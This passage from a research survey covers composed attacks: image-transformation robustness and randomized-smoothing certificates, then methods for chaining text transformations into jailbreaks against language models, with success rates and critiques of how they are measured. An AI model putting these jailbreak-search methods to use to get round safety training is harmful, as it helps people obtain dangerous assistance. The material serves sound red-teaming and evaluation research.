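Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) come closer to a test of this kind in *TSS*. They trained networks against a composition of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of pictures with about 20 kinds of corruption, such as snow and frost. At the highest severity, their CIFAR-10 network scored 67.4%, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network and 65.6% for one trained with AugMix, a method that mixes randomly altered copies of each picture. On ImageNet-C, their network scored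 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix.

So training on composed changes can help against some other changes. But the collections also contain blur, brightness and contrast, which the network had trained on. The corruptions are applied one at a time and were not chosen to fool this network.

### Searching for a robust architecture

A defender can also change how the network's layers connect. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for architectures that do well on 12 tests: clean accuracy, each of the five semantic operations alone, a chain of all five with noise, and five norm-bounded attacks. The score is the average of the 12 results, so the chain counts for one twelfth.

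Training every candidate would take too long, so the search trains one large network that contains all the candidates, then scores each candidate with the shared weights. It also merges tests whose results correlate closely and trains a small network to predict the scores. These two shortcuts cut the search from 2.5 GPU-days to half a day.

The architecture it found averaged 71.75% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.36% for the best of ten others. Under the chain it scored 12.5%, compared with 11.4%. On CIFAR-100, it led the next best by 0.17 points on average and 0.05 under the chain. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, and retraining the same architecture could easily change its score by that much.

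The attacks were also mild. The noise limit was 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit, and each semantic operation used a single step. The networks had only standard training, so the results don't show whether a better architecture would add anything to GAT.

Including the chain probably didn't change much. The 11 finished CIFAR-10 networks rank almost the same under the chain as under l-infinity PGD alone, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. The PGD noise probably explains this, since PGD alone leaves these networks with 26% to 52% accuracy, while each semantic operation alone leaves them with at least 66%.

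### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no parameters within stated intervals will change the model's answer on a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues obtain certificates with randomized smoothing. To classify a picture, the method makes many randomly altered copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the network alone.

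Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose the smoothing adds a random brightness shift from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who brightens the picture only moves the centre of that distribution. If the attacker's shift is small, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the share of votes for each class can't change much. The answer stays the same for every shift smaller than

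$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning class's share, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.4$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is about 0.51, or about half the brightness range. The shares are estimated from up to 100,000 random copies, so each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

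This argument holds only if the attacker's change and the random change combine into a single change of the same kind. Transformations with this property are called resolvable. Brightness is resolvable because adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. The composition of brightness, contrast, shifts and Gaussian blur is also resolvable.

Rotation doesn't qualify, because two turns of 15 degrees blur the picture slightly more than one turn of 30. Li and colleagues instead rotate the picture to several hundred closely spaced angles and certify the model's prediction at each angle against small l2 changes. They then prove that the picture at any angle in between is within the certified distance of one of these rotated pictures.

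### Why separate certificates don't cover a chain

A rotation certificate and a brightness certificate both cover changes to the original picture, so the brightness certificate doesn't apply once the attacker has rotated the picture, which may then be much closer to the decision boundary. The linear classifier in the previous section withstands the l-infinity noise and the l2 noise separately, so both certificates would be correct, yet the two changes together flip its prediction. In practice, the certificates may also be for different classifiers, because the best smoothing differs between transformations.

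A certificate for a chain therefore has to cover all the changes at once. For rotation followed by a brightness change of up to $b_0$ and l2 noise of up to $r$, Li and colleagues require

$$R > \sqrt{(M + r)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_b}\, b_0\right)^2}$$

$M$ bounds the distance from any rotated picture to the nearest one checked, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the random noise and brightness. All the budgets draw on the same $R$. Suppose $R$ is 1.0, $M$ is 0.6, the brightness term is 0.9 and there is no noise. Rotation alone passes and so does brightness alone, but together they come to 1.08 and fail. (Failing the condition doesn't mean that an attack exists.)

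The table shows the results on 500 CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under the attacks that Li and colleagues tried, so the true robust accuracy should lie between that figure and the certified accuracy.

| Changes allowed | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| Rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% |
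| Rotation ±10°, brightness ±10% | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| Rotation ±10°, brightness ±10%, l2 noise of 0.05 | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 68.2% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, l2 noise of 0.05 | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Slight blur, shifts up to 5 pixels, brightness and contrast ±10% | 58.2% | 67.6% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 30.4% for rotation of up to 30 degrees, 26.8% when brightness changes of up to 20% were added, and 26.6% when l2 noise of 0.05 was also added.

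Some of these intervals are at least as wide as those of the scheduled composite attack. But none of the certificates covers hue or saturation, and they cover only tiny amounts of noise. On CIFAR-10, l-infinity noise of 8/255 can have an l2 norm about 35 times the certified amount. The certificates also assume that brightness and contrast changes never clip a pixel value, whereas the attack clips every value to the valid range. They cover only one fixed order of changes, while the attacker can choose among 720.

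Smoothing reduces accuracy on clean images and makes certification slow. On ImageNet, the classifier with 30.4% certified accuracy against rotation classifies 46.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Halving the random noise raises its clean accuracy to 55.6% but lowers its certified accuracy to 9.8%. Certifying one image usually takes up to 200 seconds on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

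### Changes without a convenient formula

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) also certifies resolvable transformations. It bounds how quickly the smoothed classifier's output can change as the transformation's parameters change, and it describes compositions as a harder case than additive noise. Many common distortions, including zoom blur and pixelation, aren't resolvable.

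Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handle these by training a second network to imitate the distortion. It has the form

$$\tau(\theta, x) = H(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x))$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the distortion, $x$ is the picture, and $F_1$, $F_2$ and $H$ are networks. Since strength and picture meet in a simple sum, adding random noise at that point makes the imitation behave like a resolvable transformation in a larger space. The certified radius is then inversely proportional to a number $M^*$, which depends on how unevenly the imitation responds to changes in strength.

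In principle, the second network could imitate a whole chain of operations, with $\theta$ holding the parameters of every operation. The certificate would then depend on the accuracy of the imitation, because the proof covers the imitation and applies to the real distortion only if the error is small. Hao and colleagues derive a bound for this error and report that its effect is negligible in practice. They also use optimisation to find $M^*$, a maximum over all allowed strengths. If the optimisation missed the true maximum, the certified radius would be too large.

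## Composing text transformations against language models

Developers train language models such as GPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and other harm. A jailbreak presents such a request in a way that gets the model to answer it. Many jailbreaks transform the text, for example by translating or encoding it, and a program can chain these transformations as it chains image attacks. Each transformation is an attack operation, and the chain is an attack policy.

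Unlike an attack on an image classifier, which succeeds when the model makes a mistake, a jailbreak succeeds only if the model still interprets the request correctly and gives an answer that fits it. Text transformations also have no norm limit, since the transformed request may share no characters with the original.

When the attacker may send any text, it is harder to tell whether a combination wins because it has a larger perturbation set or because it searches the set better. The set already includes every text, so a chain can't enlarge it and can win only by searching it better. But each transformation alone reaches only a tiny part of that set, and a chain reaches texts that none of its parts can produce. Testers can still give each attack the same number of attempts per request.

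### Combined attacks in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested simple jailbreaks and hand-made combinations of them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Newer models replaced all three long ago, so the results are historical, but the comparison is unusually clean. Each attack got one attempt at each of 32 harmful requests. The researchers labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, which included misunderstandings such as describing a bath bomb when the request was about a bomb.

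One combination has three parts that were also tested individually. The table gives the number of requests on which each attack succeeded, calculated from the reported rounded percentages.

| Model | Each part alone | Most that an ensemble of the parts could break | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7, 8 and 11 | 26 | 18 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0, 5 and 12 | 17 | 21 |

With one attempt each, the combination beat its strongest component on both models. Three separate attempts with the components might have done just as well on GPT-4, but they couldn't have on Claude, because there the combination succeeded on at least four requests where every component failed.

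A longer combination broke 30 of the 32 requests on GPT-4. It also succeeded on 93% of 317 further requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. The combinations did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, apparently because it couldn't follow such complicated inputs, but simpler attacks broke it easily. An ensemble of 28 attacks broke all 32 requests on every model.

### Searching for programs with h4rm3l

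*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for combinations. It represents each jailbreak as a short program in a small language built on Python. The program combines primitives, functions that take a text and return a changed text. Some rearrange characters, and others use a second language model to rephrase the request. The search selects the primitives, their order and their settings.

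Where CAA uses crossover and mutation, h4rm3l has a language model write new programs after seeing examples of earlier ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The search picks 15 examples from a pool that starts with 22 published jailbreaks.
2. The language model writes 20 new programs.
3. The search runs each valid program on five harmful requests, and a judge model decides how many of the answers are harmful.
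4. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool.

The share of harmful answers is the only feedback, so the attack is black-box.

Picking the examples is a bandit problem, which means repeatedly choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. Always reusing the best programs could miss better ones, while picking at random wastes what the search has learned. The most successful version of h4rm3l draws a selection weight for each example from the distribution

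$$\mathrm{Beta}\left(\lambda t s,\ \lambda t (1-s)\right)$$

where $s$ is the program's score, $t$ is the round and $\lambda$ is a constant. The average weight is $s$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/(\lambda t+1)}$. For a program with a score of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.22 when $\lambda t$ is 4 and 0.05 when it is 99. Weak programs therefore have a reasonable chance in early rounds and much less chance later.

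Against GPT-4o, the 20 best programs had an average score above 80% by the tenth round. This average probably overstates their true success rate, because each score comes from only five requests. If the search had written 200 programs by then, each with a true success rate of 50%, about six would score five out of five by luck and 31 would score four out of five, so the best 20 would average 86%.

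The final test is more reliable because it uses 50 requests. The table compares the best program with the best of the 22 published jailbreaks. All six models date from before 2025.

| Model | Best published jailbreak | Best program from the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 90% |
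| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 74% |

Anthropic noticed the experiments and put extra filters on the researchers' account, so the Claude figures aren't comparable with the others.

The search found stronger attacks than it started with, but this doesn't show that chaining made them stronger. It generated 15,891 programs across all the experiments and picked the best for each model, while the published jailbreaks were not tuned this way. Doumbouya and colleagues also found that programs with more primitives generally succeeded more often. But the search builds new programs from its earlier successes, so later programs could be longer and more successful without length being the cause. A direct test would run each program's primitives separately, with the same number of attempts.

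The results depended heavily on the choice of primitives. When programs could use only two general-purpose primitives, the 20 best averaged less than 70% even after 80 rounds.

The judge, GPT-4, agreed with the human consensus on 78% of 122 responses, while individual people agreed with that consensus 93% of the time. Of the responses GPT-4 called harmful, 72% were harmful, and it identified 76% of all the harmful ones. Its false positives and misses nearly cancel in a count of harmful responses, which would be about 6% too high. They are less likely to cancel among the winning programs, because a search that rewards high scores also rewards programs whose responses GPT-4 wrongly calls harmful.

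### Random chains and repeated attempts

*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) uses a much simpler search. Its pool has 20 reversible text transformations, so a program can encode a request and decode the answer through any chain of them. Chains of two or three transformations give thousands of possibilities. For each request, the attack draws 25 chains at random and succeeds if any of them works. Huang calls this adaptive, although the model's answers don't influence which chains are tried next.

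Huang tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 320 harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The attack succeeded on 84% to 91% of requests, depending on the model, but an ensemble of the 20 single transformations did about as well with five fewer attempts. Huang concludes that a random chain may be about as effective, on average, as a single transformation. Chains have the advantage that a tester can keep generating new ones, whereas the single transformations run out after 20 attempts.

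One random chain rarely works, but if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 25 attempts would break about 88% of requests. Repeating the same attack has a similar effect, because language models' outputs are usually partly random. In an extreme case from *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small open models behind a defense, an attack that worked in less than 5% of single attempts broke 15% to 67% of requests within 100 attempts.

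A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing mismatched success rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the number of requests on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, as well as the number for the best single variant.

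The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed answers as successes, and its errors are independent. If all 25 attempts at a request fail, the judge will still record at least one success 40% of the time. Comparing 25 chains with a single transformation would then favour the chains even if none of them worked.

### How often does a pair beat both its parts?

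Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested chaining more directly in *Compositional Jailbreaking*. They ran all 132 ordered pairs of 12 transformations on 520 harmful requests and compared each pair with the two transformations in it. Each pair and each single transformation got one attempt per request. They targeted DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and deliberately avoided models with stronger safeguards, which might have blocked all the weaker transformations.

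A pair counted as successful if both transformations were still recognisable in the final text and the pair had a higher success rate than either transformation alone. Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions, depending on the model. No pair outperformed both of its parts on all three models.

Most of the transformations were weak, with average success rates between 7% and 15%, but one reached 47% to 70% alone. Adding it to a weaker transformation usually raised the success rate above the weaker one's. The pair generally did worse than the strong transformation alone, however, so this increase is not evidence of a gain from chaining.

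Some transformations undid each other's effects. If the first transformation changed individual characters, the second often couldn't transform the text without undoing those changes. In other pairs, both changes survived but the attack still failed. One group of these pairs succeeded on an average of 0.76% of requests.

Even the 5% to 14% may be too high. The researchers calculated each pair's success rate only on requests where both changes survived, but each part's rate on all 520, so the pair may have faced easier requests. With 134 surviving requests, a success rate of 15% has a standard error of about three points, so a few pairs could also beat their parts by luck. Each pair had to beat only the better of its two parts, while an ensemble of the two would have had two attempts.

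The model may also fail to understand long or heavily encoded rewrites. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports 10,500 responses from five open models. Encoding requests or combining several changes reduced harmful answers almost to zero, but failures to understand rose sharply. A test that records only harmful answers would make these models look safer than they are, because a more capable model might understand the same text and answer it.

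### Evidence from newer models

Recent searches combine larger pieces than single text transformations. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes each attack by its strategy, encoding and persona, then uses mutation and crossover to make new ones. *RedDarwin* (2026) evolves whole attack procedures against frontier models by revising one attack, merging the mechanisms of two, or inventing a new one. A search that keeps only the strongest attacks might discard ones that rarely succeed alone but can still be useful parents.

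Combining parts of different attacks can work well on newer models. *MT-JailBench* (2026) covers attacks that unfold over several messages. It combines the part of one attack that writes the messages with the part of another that decides how to proceed. The new attack had a higher success rate than both its sources on 19 of 21 models. On several models, it beat one of them by more than 20 percentage points. However, the attack replaces components instead of running one text transformation on another's output.

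*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling and Combination* (2026) uses a planner to choose combinations of text and image strategies. The planner was more effective than random selection. In tests on GPT-5, it never chose some of the text strategies.

In the largest test on recent flagship models, *AI Security Leaderboard* from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks in July 2026. Each jailbreak used at most one text or media transformation because chaining transformations tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't parse. The other blocks add elements such as a persona or a follow-up message.

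The search covered 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
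| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert left out blocks that seemed unlikely to help, and some blocks in the random set had little effect or made success less likely. As with CAA's random policies, choosing good parts mattered far more than combining several. The experiment compares two ways of choosing combinations, so it doesn't measure how much a combination improves on its strongest block.

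The counts may be too low because the automated judge missed many successes. On 600 human-labelled responses, it missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates held for every combination, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't rule out rare successes. Finding none in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations succeeding. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly adjust to the target's answers because of their cost, although they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.
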